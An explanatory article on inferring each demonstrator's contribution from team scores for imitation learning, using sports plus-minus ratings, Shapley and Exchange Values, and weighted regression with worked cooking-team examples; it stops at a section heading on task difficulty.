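# Estimating individual demonstrator quality from team scores: methods from sports plus-minus ratings

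## Judging individuals when only the team is scored

Estimating demonstrator quality from team scores means working out how much each member helped or harmed the team when only the team as a whole gets a score. The problem arises when engineers train an AI system on recordings of people, or other AI systems, working together and want it to learn only from the members who helped. Sports analysts have faced much the same problem for decades, since clubs hire players individually but a game's final score is for the whole team.

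A company might want its car to drive like the careful drivers in a collection of recordings. Each recording shows several cars in city traffic, and the mix of drivers changes from one recording to the next. Someone has counted the incidents in each recording, but nobody has worked out who caused them. The video game Overcooked poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Two players share a kitchen, the game counts the soups they deliver together, and players change partners between sessions. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) used driving as their motivating example and ran experiments on Overcooked.

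Imitation learning means training a system to copy recorded behaviour. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, engineers train a model to predict which action the recorded person took in each situation, then let the model act on its predictions. A demonstrator is a person or AI agent whose recorded behaviour may be used in this training. An episode is one scored piece of work, such as a cooking session, by a team whose members stay the same throughout. The team score is the single number the whole team gets for an episode.

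Dividing a team's score among its members is a case of credit assignment. Researchers face a form of this problem even when they train a single AI agent, because they must decide which of its many steps led to the final result. With several agents, they must divide the credit across agents as well as across time, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

### Two shortcuts

A developer could skip credit assignment and imitate everyone, or imitate only the episodes with high scores. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose any pair of cooks in a kitchen delivers ten soups, adjusted for each cook's effect on the total. Ana adds six soups, Dee adds two, Ben adds one, and Carl, who tends to stand in front of the counter, lowers the total by two. The developer knows none of this and has only the following records.

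| Session | Cooks | Soups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana and Carl | 14 |
| 2 | Ana and Carl | 14 |
| 3 | Ana and Dee | 18 |
| 4 | Ben and Dee | 13 |
| 5 | Carl and Dee | 10 |
| 6 | Ben and Carl | 9 |

Six sessions with two cooks each make twelve individual performances, and four of them are Carl's. If a system imitates everyone, a third of the performances it copies are by the one person who does harm. Keeping only the best three sessions doesn't reduce that share. Those are the three sessions with Ana, so the developer has in effect selected people for having cooked with her. Two of the six remaining performances are Carl's, and none are Ben's, even though Ben helps a little.

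Averaging each cook's team scores does not fix the method. Carl averages 11.75 soups and Ben 11, because Carl had Ana as a partner twice and Ben never did. Comparing sessions 4 and 5 is more informative because Dee was the partner in both. Dee and Ben made 13 soups, while Dee and Carl made 10. All the methods in the following sections build on that comparison.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both shortcuts. Some experiments used 100 simulated cooks, a quarter of them programmed to obstruct, and others used recordings of human players. The researchers trained one imitator on all the demonstrators, a second on the higher-scoring half of the episodes, and a third on the half of the demonstrators with the higher Exchange Value. A demonstrator's Exchange Value is the expected change in team score when they replace another demonstrator chosen at random. The figures below are the imitators' average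 scores in two kitchen layouts.

| Layout and demonstrators | Everyone | High-scoring episodes | Selected individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room, a quarter obstructive | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Coordination Ring, a quarter obstructive | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Cramped Room, human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Coordination Ring, human players | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |

The first row is what we would expect from the invented kitchen. In the second row, the simple filter scored 2.2 higher, but this gap is smaller than the standard deviation of about 2.5 across the five training runs, so the result is closer to a tie than a win. With human players, selecting individuals improved on imitating everyone by about a tenth. Selecting individuals seems to help most when some demonstrators do real damage, and even then it does not always help.

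Some recent work still filters whole episodes. *MisoDICE* (Bui and Mai, 2025) starts with unlabelled team recordings of mixed quality and first sorts entire recordings into expert and inferior ones. This is reasonable if good and bad demonstrators mostly work in separate teams, but it cannot distinguish Carl from his teammates.

The same difficulty arises in teams of AI agents. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system in which a main agent assigns research questions to subagents and writes an answer from their reports. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that led to a good score. Successful runs sometimes contained misleading reports, and failed runs contained useful ones that the main agent failed to use. Before this training, 27% of subagent reports were helpful. When the researchers scored every subagent by the team's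 result, the share fell to 21%. When they instead had another AI model judge each report separately and withheld undeserved credit and blame, it rose from 27% to 32%.

The rise in helpfulness calls for some caution, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of judgment that had guided the training, but the fall does not have that problem. Final-answer accuracy moved in the same directions by smaller amounts, from 72.5% to 71.0% with shared credit and to 73.5% with separate credit.

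Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, argue that when one robot arm does its part flawlessly but another drops its end of the load, training on the whole recording penalises both. They estimated a separate credit for each arm's actions and trained only on actions with positive credit. In one failed lift they present, the left arm received the lower credit, and the video shows it failing to grasp the handle.

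Both groups had more to go on than a team score. Wu and colleagues' judge could read each report next to the correct answer, and Xu and colleagues could follow each arm's movements step by step. An analyst should use such evidence where it exists, but it often isn't enough. According to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), automatic methods that have the full record of a multi-agent run find the decisive mistake in only about a third of failed runs. Judging each person's conduct in each episode is also often impractical, and the analyst must then rely mostly on the team scores and the lists of who took part.

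### What sports analysts did about it

Plus-minus ratings were first used in hockey. According to the ice hockey wiki on Fandom, the Montreal Canadiens began keeping plus-minus figures for their players in the 1950s, and the National Hockey League has compiled them officially since the 1967–68 season. A player gets +1 when his team scores while he is on the ice and −1 when it concedes. The statistic is attractive because hockey offers little else to count. *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (2012) points out that play is continuous, players come and go all the time, and goals are rare.

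The raw plus-minus is a team's net score while a given member takes part, with no adjustment for who else took part. The Washington Times (2004) gave an example from a basketball game that the Dallas Mavericks lost to Miami by one point. Miami outscored Dallas by 17 points while one Dallas player was on the floor, and Dallas outscored Miami by 16 while he was on the bench. One game is not enough to show whether he played badly, and he may have played mostly against Miami's best five players.

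The fault that inflated Carl's raw plus-minus is a general one. A weak starter will usually have a good raw plus-minus if his fellow starters are excellent.

The correction came out of a chance meeting around 2000. Mark Cuban, the owner of the Mavericks, ran into Wayne Winston, who had once taught him statistics, and asked whether Winston had any way to improve the team. Winston and his friend Jeff Sagarin, who computed team rankings for a newspaper, built a rating system called WINVAL. For every stretch of play, they recorded all ten players on the floor, the length of the stretch, and the score at its start and end. They adjusted each player's rating for the other nine. Cuban paid for the system and used it, but he did not think it was enough to decide whom to hire. He said, "I think it's because we don't collect the right data."

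WINVAL was a private product. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, published the first detailed account of how to compute such ratings, with results for two National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons. The ratings became known as adjusted plus-minus. Raw plus-minus started in hockey, but Macdonald (2012) remarks that the advanced versions developed faster in basketball. Macdonald built comparable models for hockey only in 2011.

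The next big change was ridge regression, which pulls every rating towards zero. In *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, Sill (2010) used it in place of ordinary regression and found that it predicted unseen games better. Analysts call the resulting ratings regularized adjusted plus-minus.

Baseball had less need to infer individual value from team scores. As Rosenbaum observes, the game consists of repeated contests between one pitcher and one batter, so individual statistics already capture most of what a player does. Analysts instead had to decide how to measure very different contributions on one scale, and whom to compare players with. They use wins above replacement, the number of wins a player adds beyond what a readily available substitute would. SABR's *WAA vs. WAR* quotes a definition in which the substitute comes from the top minor-league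 level.

The phrase dates to at least 1992, when Brock Hanke's *The Baseball Sabermetric* published rankings under that name, according to Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart*. The same page traces most current versions to a 2008 framework and describes the measure as "really just an idea of how to value players". The competing versions differ on dozens of details. For judging demonstrators, baseball's useful contribution is the baseline, while the methods for separating teammates come from basketball and hockey.

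### Coefficients and standard errors

Adjusted plus-minus uses regression, a way of choosing the numbers in a formula so that it fits the data as closely as possible. In the cooking example, the formula is a starting figure plus one number, called a coefficient, for each cook present. A computer chooses the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual soups across all six sessions. Here the fit is perfect, and Ben's coefficient is three soups higher than Carl's.

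Rosenbaum interprets basketball coefficients by imagining that one player replaces another while the same four teammates and five opponents, whoever they are, stay on the court. The difference between the two players' coefficients is the predicted change in the scoring margin. Statisticians call this "holding the other players constant". The prediction is based on past line-ups, and that particular swap need not have been observed. It can be wrong if, for instance, the player depends on one particular teammate.

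Real scores also contain luck. If Ben and Dee cooked together again, they might make 11 soups or 15, and the coefficients would change. If the same people, with the same abilities, repeated the whole set of episodes many times, the analyst would get a slightly different coefficient for Ben each time. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. As a rule of thumb, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

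The ratings can have large errors. Six of Rosenbaum's top twenty players were surprising names, with standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points per 100 possessions (a possession is one team's turn with the ball). With a standard error of 5, a player rated +8 could plausibly have a true value anywhere from −2 to +18, so he might be slightly hurting his team or be one of the best players in the league. A developer who simply chooses the top-rated demonstrators to imitate will include some who were just lucky.

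### Where demonstration data differ from sport

Basketball coaches substitute constantly, so Rosenbaum had more than 60,000 stretches of play a year to rate about 420 players. Franzmeyer and colleagues had far less data in their experiments with the combat game StarCraft. They used 100 teams of three to six members, drawn from a pool of 200 agents, or an average of 1.5 to 3 teams per agent. Many real collections will have even fewer teams per demonstrator, and some teams never change members.

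Sport also supplies an opponent and an undisputed score. A basketball margin compares two teams under the same conditions, and the regression can adjust for the opponent's strength. Cooks and research assistants usually face a task instead, and if some people get harder tasks, their ratings will be too low unless the analyst has some measure of difficulty. The score may also cover only part of what matters. For example, a driver who avoids traffic incidents by blocking the road would still do well on a count of incidents.

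Sports records also show which players were on the floor, whereas publishers of human data often remove identities. The human cooking recordings that Franzmeyer and colleagues used give each player a new identifier in each session. If every demonstrator appears only once, there is no way to rank two teammates from the scores alone, so the researchers had to group players by similar behaviour before they could estimate anything.

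Demonstration data are richer in one respect than the line-ups and scores Winston and Sagarin worked from, because a recording made for imitation contains what each demonstrator did at every step.

The purpose also differs. A club that signs a player adds him to a team of different players, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues fill every position on the team with copies of the trained imitator. Someone who is valuable alongside different teammates may not be valuable on a team of copies.

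The work follows a fairly fixed order. The analyst defines "contribution" and fits a regression of team scores on who took part. The analyst then turns to the demonstrators whom the data can barely separate, because they nearly always work together or appear in few episodes. Evidence about their own behaviour may help distinguish them. The next steps are to pick a baseline, test whether contributions are additive, and rearrange the teams if possible. The analyst then checks the ratings against episodes not used to produce them, and only after that chooses whom to imitate.

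## Deciding what a demonstrator's contribution means

Before rating anyone, an analyst has to choose a comparison. Ana's contribution to a kitchen could be the difference between its score with her and its score with nobody in her place, or with another cook in her place. These two differences can be very different in size, and team scores often contain no information about how a kitchen does with a place left empty.

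### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known definition of an individual's share in a joint result. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. The definition starts with a function v that gives the result v(S) that each possible group S would achieve. A group with no members achieves zero.

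A group can be assembled one member at a time, in any order. A member's marginal contribution in a given order is the change in the group's result when they join the members already there. Their Shapley value is the average of their marginal contributions over all possible orders.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrated the idea with gloves. Suppose one person owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her marginal contribution is a dollar in two-thirds of the possible arrival orders and her Shapley value is 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only if he arrives after her and before the other right-glove owner. That happens in one of the six orders, so his value is 17 cents.

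For a pool N of n people, the general formula is:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over all groups S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of people in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those people arrive before i. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) explains that this is the only rule with the following four properties. The values add up to v(N), the result of the whole pool. Members who make the same difference to every group get the same value. Someone who never makes any difference gets zero. If two games are combined by adding their results, each person's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two games.

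### Why one team size is not enough

Every term in the formula compares a group with the same group plus one person. For the gloves, the calculation used the worth of groups of one, two and three people. If cooks always work in pairs, the analyst knows v only for pairs, so every comparison in the formula lacks at least one of its two numbers. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) makes the general point that the formula is undefined when some groups' values are missing.

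We can fill the gaps by assigning a value of zero to every group that isn't the size of a team. Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez (2010), in *Rankings and values for team games*, studied games of this kind and showed that they have essentially one ranking of the players. To calculate the Shapley value, suppose the players join one at a time. The player who completes a team of the right size gets credit for its entire score, and the next player to join loses the same amount, because the group is now too big. Averaged over all orders of joining, a player's value is 1/n times the difference between the mean score of the teams that include them and the mean score of the teams that don't, where n is the number of players.

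That ranking is reasonable, but the amounts mean little because they depend on the false assumption that one cook alone, or three together, would deliver no soup.

Football has the same difficulty, since a side normally has eleven players. *A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value to Measure the Players' Contribution* (Cefis, Metulini and Carpita, 2026) avoids it by treating the players who took part in the passing before a shot as the group, and a model's estimate of the chance of a goal as the group's worth. The groups then vary in size, but very few of the possible groups occur. Eighteen AC Milan players could form almost 200,000 groups of up to ten, and about 430 of these appeared in the 2022–23 season.

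Cefis and colleagues therefore averaged only over groups compatible with the ones that appeared. The resulting values describe a player's contribution in the situations he was actually in, but they no longer generally add up to the team's result. The published statistic also divides each value by its standard error, so a small contribution can rank above a large one if it is measured more precisely. The method requires records of who passed to whom, so an analyst with only team scores can't use it.

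### The Exchange Value

Franzmeyer and colleagues selected demonstrators using Exchange Value (EV), in which Ana replaces a random member of a team she is not in. This swap keeps the team the same size, so the analyst doesn't need to know how a smaller or larger team would have done.

The general definition covers teams of every size. Franzmeyer and colleagues also give a version for data with fixed team sizes, which uses only swaps within teams of those sizes. With a single size it reduces to a simple difference:

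EV of i = mean score of all possible teams that include i − mean score of all possible teams that do not

The two definitions are closely related. Where v exists for groups of every size, Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that

EV = n/(n − 1) × (Shapley value − v(N)/n)

Because Shapley values add up to v(N), the term v(N)/n is the average Shapley value. The formula subtracts this average from each person's value and then scales the result up slightly, since the Exchange Value compares a person with the n − 1 others rather than with a group that includes that person. Both steps are the same for everyone, so ranking people by Shapley value or by Exchange Value always gives the same order.

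For the gloves, the average Shapley value is 33 cents. The left glove's owner has an Exchange Value of 3/2 × (67 − 33), or 50 cents, and each right glove's owner has −25 cents. The negative values mean that owners of right gloves are less useful, on average, than the person they would replace, even though they never make any group poorer. A developer who throws out everyone with a negative Exchange Value will therefore throw out some people who help. Exchange Values also would not change if every cook in a kitchen became two soups better.

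The relation to regression is simplest under the additive model, in which a team's expected score is a constant plus the sum of its members' contributions. Replacing Ben with Ana then changes the score by Ana's contribution minus Ben's, whoever else is in the team. Averaging over everyone she might replace gives

EV of i = contribution of i − mean contribution of the others

The coefficients in an adjusted plus-minus regression estimate these contributions. A demonstrator's Exchange Value is their coefficient minus the mean coefficient of the other demonstrators, so an analyst who has run the regression can get it by subtraction. In a pool of 200 demonstrators, subtracting the mean of all the coefficients instead gives nearly the same value, because the two results differ only by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 1.005.

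When all teams have the same size, we have to choose a zero point for contributions. Suppose a pair scores 14. The constant could be 10 and the two contributions +4 and 0, or the constant could be zero and the contributions +9 and +5. Both versions predict the same score for every pair, provided everyone else's contribution also goes up by five in the second version. The scores can therefore show only the difference between the two people's contributions, which is four in both versions.

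Yan and colleagues prove more generally that when a model has separate effects for individuals and for particular pairs of teammates, scores from a single team size are not always enough to determine them all. The Exchange Value does not require contributions to be additive, because the average over all possible teams is defined whether or not they are. Only the shortcut of computing it from regression coefficients requires additivity.

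### Four demonstrators who choose their partners

The definition refers to all possible teams, but real collections contain only the teams that happened to form. A second invented example, with no randomness in the scores, shows how much this can matter. Four demonstrators, A, B, C and D, work in pairs. A contributes +4, B and C contribute 0, and D contributes −4. Each pair scores 10 plus the sum of its members' contributions. A usually works with B, and C usually works with D.

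| Pair | Score | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 14 | 8 |
| C and D | 6 | 8 |
| A and C | 14 | 2 |
| B and D | 6 | 2 |
| A and D | 10 | 2 |
| B and C | 10 | 2 |

An analyst who doesn't know the contributions might average each person's team scores, or take the average score of the episodes with that person and subtract the average score of the episodes without them. The next table compares both estimates with the true Exchange Values.

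| Demonstrator | True contribution | Mean team score | Episodes with minus episodes without | True Exchange Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +4 | 13.3 | +6.67 | +5.33 |
| B | 0 | 12.0 | +4.00 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 8.0 | −4.00 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 6.7 | −6.67 | −5.33 |

B and C are equally good, but B's mean team score is four points higher, entirely because B spent eight of twelve episodes with A, while C spent eight of twelve with D. C would have to contribute 4.8 points, more than A does, to match B's average. Collecting more data would not help if the four kept pairing up in the same proportions. Every number in the table would be the same after 2,400 episodes.

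The true Exchange Values weight the six pairs equally. B's three pairs score 14, 10 and 6, which average 10, and the three pairs without B also average 10, so B's Exchange Value is 0. The pairs with A average 12.67 and those without A average 7.33, so A's Exchange Value is 5.33. The additive formula gives the same value for A, since A's contribution of 4 minus the others' mean of −1.33 is 5.33.

Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the simple with-and-without estimate is unbiased only if the groups are a uniformly random sample. Each pair would then appear about equally often in a large collection, and the simple estimate would be close to the correct one. Otherwise, the simple estimate rates B too high, because B has a strong partner, and rates C too low. Raw plus-minus has the same fault, and *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how it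 penalises a skilled player on a weak team.

Subtracting a team's score without a player from its score with him does not fix this. Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, call the difference the player's net plus-minus and point out that it ignores the strength of the other players. Their worked example also happens to show how much the result depends on the weight given to each match. A footballer plays 60 minutes of one match, during which his team concedes a goal, and 30 minutes of another, during which it scores two. In the 30 minutes he misses of the first match nobody scores, and in the 60 he misses of the second his team scores three. Kharrat and colleagues add the per-minute rates from the two matches and find that the team does equally well with and without him. Dividing total goal difference by total minutes instead gives the team a gain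 of one goal per 90 minutes with him and three without him.

People rarely choose teams at random. Yan and colleagues mention that a basketball coach may leave a star out of the starting line-up against a much weaker opponent to avoid injury. The star's record then contains a disproportionate number of hard games. If a workplace manager chooses the teams, or demonstrators choose their own partners, their choices could distort ratings in either direction.

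Equal weighting fixes the four-person example, but it makes the estimate noisier. Two episodes by A and C count as much as eight by A and B, so luck in the rarer pairs has more influence. If luck moved each score by about three points, the standard error of B's Exchange Value would be 1.5 points with equal weighting, up from 1.2 for the biased estimate. This increase is small compared with the four-point error that equal weighting removes.

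A more serious drawback is that equal weighting requires every possible team to have worked together at least once. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues ran all 7,140 possible teams of three from a pool of 36 agents, which they could do because the agents were programs. But a pool of 200 agents, the size Franzmeyer and colleagues used for StarCraft, could form more than 1.3 million teams of three.

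Data can be missing even in small pools. *Game Arena* (2026) reports on eight AI models playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret opponents among them. It grouped the models into 28 pairs and compared the pairs' win rates. About 48% of the possible comparisons between pairs had no data, and one ranking method produced a three-way tie for first place, possibly in part because of the missing comparisons. The paper turned to cooperative game theory instead.

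Regression can fill some gaps by assuming that contributions add up. Suppose A and D had never worked together. A and C score four more than B and C, so A contributes four more than B. A and B score the same as A and C, so B and C contribute equally. B and D score four less than B and C, so D contributes four less than C. These differences are correct, and they do not depend on how often each pair worked together. They would be wrong if, for example, B and C had unusual trouble cooperating.

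### Past credit, new teams and copies

People use ratings to divide credit for past results, to predict how someone would do in a new team, and to choose whom a system should imitate. The same demonstrator can rate well for one of these purposes and badly for another, so even a perfect estimate may be the wrong one for a given decision.

Dividing credit, for example to share out a bonus, requires amounts that add up to the result, as Shapley values do. Exchange Values always add up to zero across the pool, so they cannot be used this way, and Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against using them to judge people. Yan and colleagues explain that a division of credit can be read either as what each member deserves or as a prediction of what members could get by bargaining, since those who get too little can leave and work with someone else.

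Credit for the past also depends on the circumstances in which people acted. In *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, Deshpande and Jensen (2016) object that the usual basketball measures don't account for context, so they rate players by their effect on the chance of victory. By this measure, a basket in the last minute of a tied game counts for a great deal, while the same basket with a thirty-point lead counts for almost nothing. That seems a fair way to describe who won the game, but it is less obviously a good way to judge skill, because players don't control how close the score is when they get the ball.

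To predict how a person will do in a new team, an analyst has to separate the person's effect from that of their usual partners. Yan and colleagues trained their 36 agents in twelve groups of three and then mixed them. Agents that had trained together coordinated much better than agents that had not. An agent's results with its original partners fairly describe what it achieved with them, but would overestimate how well it would do with agents it had not trained with. The Exchange Value averages over all possible teammates from the pool, which suits a team drawn at random. When choosing someone for a particular team, the analyst would want to know how the person does with those teammates or similar ones.

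Imitation raises a different problem, because Franzmeyer and colleagues put the trained system in every position. If contributions were strictly additive, this would not change how demonstrators rank. Two copies of A would score 10 + 4 + 4 = 18, and the person with the highest Exchange Value would also make the best team of copies. But 18 is higher than any score in the records, and no episode contains two people who behave like A. A may do well by leaving the washing-up to B, and a team of two A's might then leave it undone.

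In Shapley's glove example, an extreme case, the owner of the left glove has the highest Shapley value and the highest Exchange Value, but a team of her copies has only left gloves and earns nothing. The system may also be unable to learn what makes a demonstrator good. If A succeeds by reacting to things that the recording leaves out, such as a partner's tone of voice, an imitator may copy A's movements but miss their timing. A developer can't tell this from a rating based on A's team scores, and has to train the imitator and score a team of copies to find out.

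## Setting up the regression of team scores on who took part

The regression needs one row for each episode, with the team score, the team's members, the length of the episode and anything else that may have affected the result. An analyst can then estimate all the demonstrators' contributions at once.

### Cutting the record into episodes

A new episode starts whenever someone joins or leaves. In basketball this happens at each substitution. In football, Kharrat and colleagues also start a new episode when the referee sends a player off.

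Sometimes one line-up begins a piece of work and another finishes it. Jacobs, who reconstructed NBA games of the 1980s and 1990s from broadcast video, credited each line-up with half of any such possession. Crediting either line-up with the whole possession produced almost identical ratings, with correlations above 0.999. This suggests the choice matters little for short, repetitive work such as cooking soup. It is weaker evidence about a software project, where someone may spend a week on groundwork that raises the team's score only after they leave.

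The episode scores should add up to the total for the whole session, and Jacobs excluded any game where they didn't match the official result. Very short episodes also need a rule, because points per possession is undefined for a stint with no possessions. Jacobs discarded such stints, while *Dummy RAPM* (Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) merged them with the next stint, which keeps any points scored in them.

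### The model in matrix form

In a contest between two sides, each player gets a column. The entry is +1 if the player is on the home side in that episode, −1 if on the away side, and 0 if absent. The model predicts the home side's margin as a constant, plus the contributions of the home players, minus those of the away players. For all episodes together, this is

y = Xβ + ε

Here y lists the scores, and β lists the unknown contributions and the constant. The design matrix X has one row for each episode and one column for each unknown, and ε is luck and whatever else the model leaves out.

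Weighted least squares chooses the β that minimizes the sum, over all episodes, of w × (actual score − predicted score)², where w is the episode's weight. The solution is

β̂ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy

W is a square table with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. W has to appear twice in the formula, but the course notes *Lecture 4*, which work through adjusted plus-minus with data from the 2024–25 NBA season, omit the first W, apparently by mistake.

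If y is the margin per 100 possessions and w is the number of possessions, the player entries of XᵀWy are 100 times each player's raw plus-minus. XᵀWX records how much each pair of players appeared together or against each other. Multiplying XᵀWy by the inverse of XᵀWX removes the part of each raw plus-minus that came from the other players.

Some analysts, including Jacobs, give each player one column for attack and another for defence. This shows where a player helps, but it doubles the number of contributions to estimate.

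### Solving the four-demonstrator example

The four demonstrators from the previous section have no opponents, so each entry is 1 if the demonstrator took part and 0 if not. Episodes by the same pair all had the same score, so we can combine them into one row weighted by the number of episodes.

| Pair | Constant | A | B | C | D | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
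| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

We set the average contribution to zero. The constant is then the mean score of the 24 episodes, which is 10. A's twelve episodes scored 160 in total, 40 more than twelve average episodes would. Part of this surplus is A's own work in all twelve, and the rest comes from B in eight of them, C in two and D in two. The same reasoning gives one equation for each person:

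- 12A + 8B + 2C + 2D = 40
- 8A + 12B + 2C + 2D = 24
- 2A + 2B + 12C + 8D = −24
- 2A + 2B + 8C + 12D = −40

Subtracting B's equation from A's gives 4A − 4B = 16, so A contributes four more than B. Likewise, C contributes four more than D. Adding the equations for A and B gives 20(A + B) + 4(C + D) = 64. The contributions sum to zero, so C + D = −(A + B), and therefore A + B = 4. The solution is A = +4, B = 0, C = 0 and D = −4, which exactly matches the true contributions.

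B's surplus of 24 points came entirely from partners. Eight episodes with A added 32 points, and two with D took away 8.

### Teams without opponents

Scores from teams that are all the same size show only the differences between people, so setting the average contribution to zero was a choice. Every row of the matrix has two 1s in the demonstrators' columns, so those four columns add up to twice the constant column. XᵀWX therefore has no inverse, and the equations have infinitely many solutions.

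Statistical software often deals with this by dropping a column. If it drops D's, the constant becomes 2, D's coefficient is set to 0, and the others become 8, 4 and 4. Subtracting the average of all four coefficients, 4, from each one recovers the earlier solution.

Sport has a version of this problem, since a basketball row has five +1s and five −1s, and raising every player's rating by the same amount doesn't change the predicted margin. The constant is still measurable because it is the home side's advantage when the two line-ups are equally good. Without opponents, the constant mixes the ease of the task with the general quality of the pool, so good cooks in a badly designed kitchen can produce the same scores as mediocre cooks in a well-designed one.

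Teams of different sizes would fix the overall level of the coefficients, but each coefficient would then measure what a person adds compared with an empty place. Lecture 4 points out that basketball teams never play four against five, so this comparison has little meaning there. Football teams sometimes play short-handed. Kharrat and colleagues fill the place of the first player sent off with an imaginary player, whose estimated contribution is −1.25 goals per 90 minutes.

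Basketball analysts often give all rarely used players a shared value of zero and measure everyone else against them. Deleting these players' columns can cause problems when the analyst pulls ratings towards zero, as in ridge regression. Watts and colleagues found that a home line-up with one such player did 1.59 points worse per 100 possessions than its other members' ratings implied. Recording how many rarely used players were on each side improved predictions in 13 of 16 seasons, though the average error fell by only 0.3%.

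If the same agents take part in every episode, every column contains only 1s, so the regression cannot separate their effects. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) handled this case for teams of AI agents by giving each agent a column for every action it could take. With three agents and two possible actions each, a row has six entries, three of which are 1. A single ridge regression then divides the team's reward among the actions. The level of each agent's values is again arbitrary, but it cancels because the method compares the value of the chosen action with that agent's average. In a simulated team of 16, the squared error of the credits was a thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the team's reward. A developer can use these credits to decide which actions to encourage, but not to judge which agents are better.

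### Choosing which score to predict

Basketball analysts usually predict the margin per 100 possessions. Ilardi (2007), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus*, used the margin per minute because it is easier to understand, but came to suspect that using possessions gives slightly more precise ratings. For cooks, the outcome could be soups per ten minutes, or total soups if all sessions are equally long.

Recording only success or failure discards information. If the target is ten soups, a pair that makes eleven looks the same as a pair that makes twenty. Sometimes success or failure is the only result available, as when a team's program either passes its tests or fails. The usual model then adds each member's contribution to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Adding contributions to the probability itself could produce predictions below 0%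 or above 100%.

For the ratings described earlier, Deshpande and Jensen instead predict the change in the home team's chance of winning. In their example, losing a five-point lead in the last minute of the first half cuts this chance from 72% to 56%, but letting a 30-point lead shrink to 25 in the last minute of the game leaves it at 100%.

To use this measure, they needed the chance of winning for every lead at every moment, which they estimated from seven earlier seasons. Even with that much data, simply counting wins was not good enough. Only one home team had trailed by 18 points after five minutes, and it won, so counting alone would put the chance at 100%. They pooled similar leads and times and added some imaginary results to steady the estimates. Few collections of demonstrations come with that much comparable past data.

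The regression covered 35,799 stints and 488 players from the 2013–14 season. Probably no player changed his team's chances of winning by more than a percentage point or two per stint. The resulting ranks were very uncertain, and LeBron James could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 3rd to 317th.

Deshpande and Jensen also gave each team its own term, so a player's rating is relative to his team's average. A developer who compares ratings across teams without adding that term back may undervalue people from a team where everyone is good. They warn that their ratings describe past results and are unsuitable for forecasting. To choose whom to imitate, I would normally start with the margin.

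The regression can also use a more frequent event in place of the score. Hockey teams take roughly ten shots for every goal, so Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, fitted models to shots as well as goals and converted the results to goals. Alex Ovechkin's attacking rating at even strength was about the same, 0.46 goals per hour from goals and 0.45 from shots, but the standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.07 when shots were used. Sidney Crosby's rating fell by half, from 0.83 to 0.42. Counting shots ignores how well a player shoots, which may explain part of the drop. Counting onions put into pots would give more data than counting soups, but it would favour a cook who fills pots and never serves the soup.

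### Weighting the episodes

If a team scores a two-point basket in a one-possession stint, its rate is 200 points per 100 possessions. The stints in Jacobs's collection averaged 3.4 possessions, so extreme rates like this are common. Jacobs assumes the variance of luck is σ²/w, where w is the number of possessions in the stint and σ² is a constant. Under that assumption, weighting each stint by its possessions gives the most precise estimates ordinary weighted least squares can achieve.

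Lecture 4 fits its first model without these weights. The model's top ten players include Mouhamed Gueye, Devin Carter and Isaiah Wong but not Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the season's Most Valuable Player, who had by far the best raw plus-minus. This is probably partly because the model gives a one-possession stint as much weight as a long one.

Some analysts also weight episodes by importance. Rosenbaum gave extra weight to close finishes and little or none to play after the result was settled. Lecture 4 gives a stint full weight if the lead at its start is under 10 points and no weight if it is over 30, with a sliding scale in between. Carter moves from third place to first under this scheme.

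Ignoring decided episodes makes sense if people stop trying once the outcome is clear. A developer who ignores them for that reason should probably also exclude them from the recordings used for imitation. Ignoring them shrinks the sample, and the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Watts and colleagues kept all decided stints so that their predictions would add up to the final margin.

### Task difficulty and who gets the hard tasks

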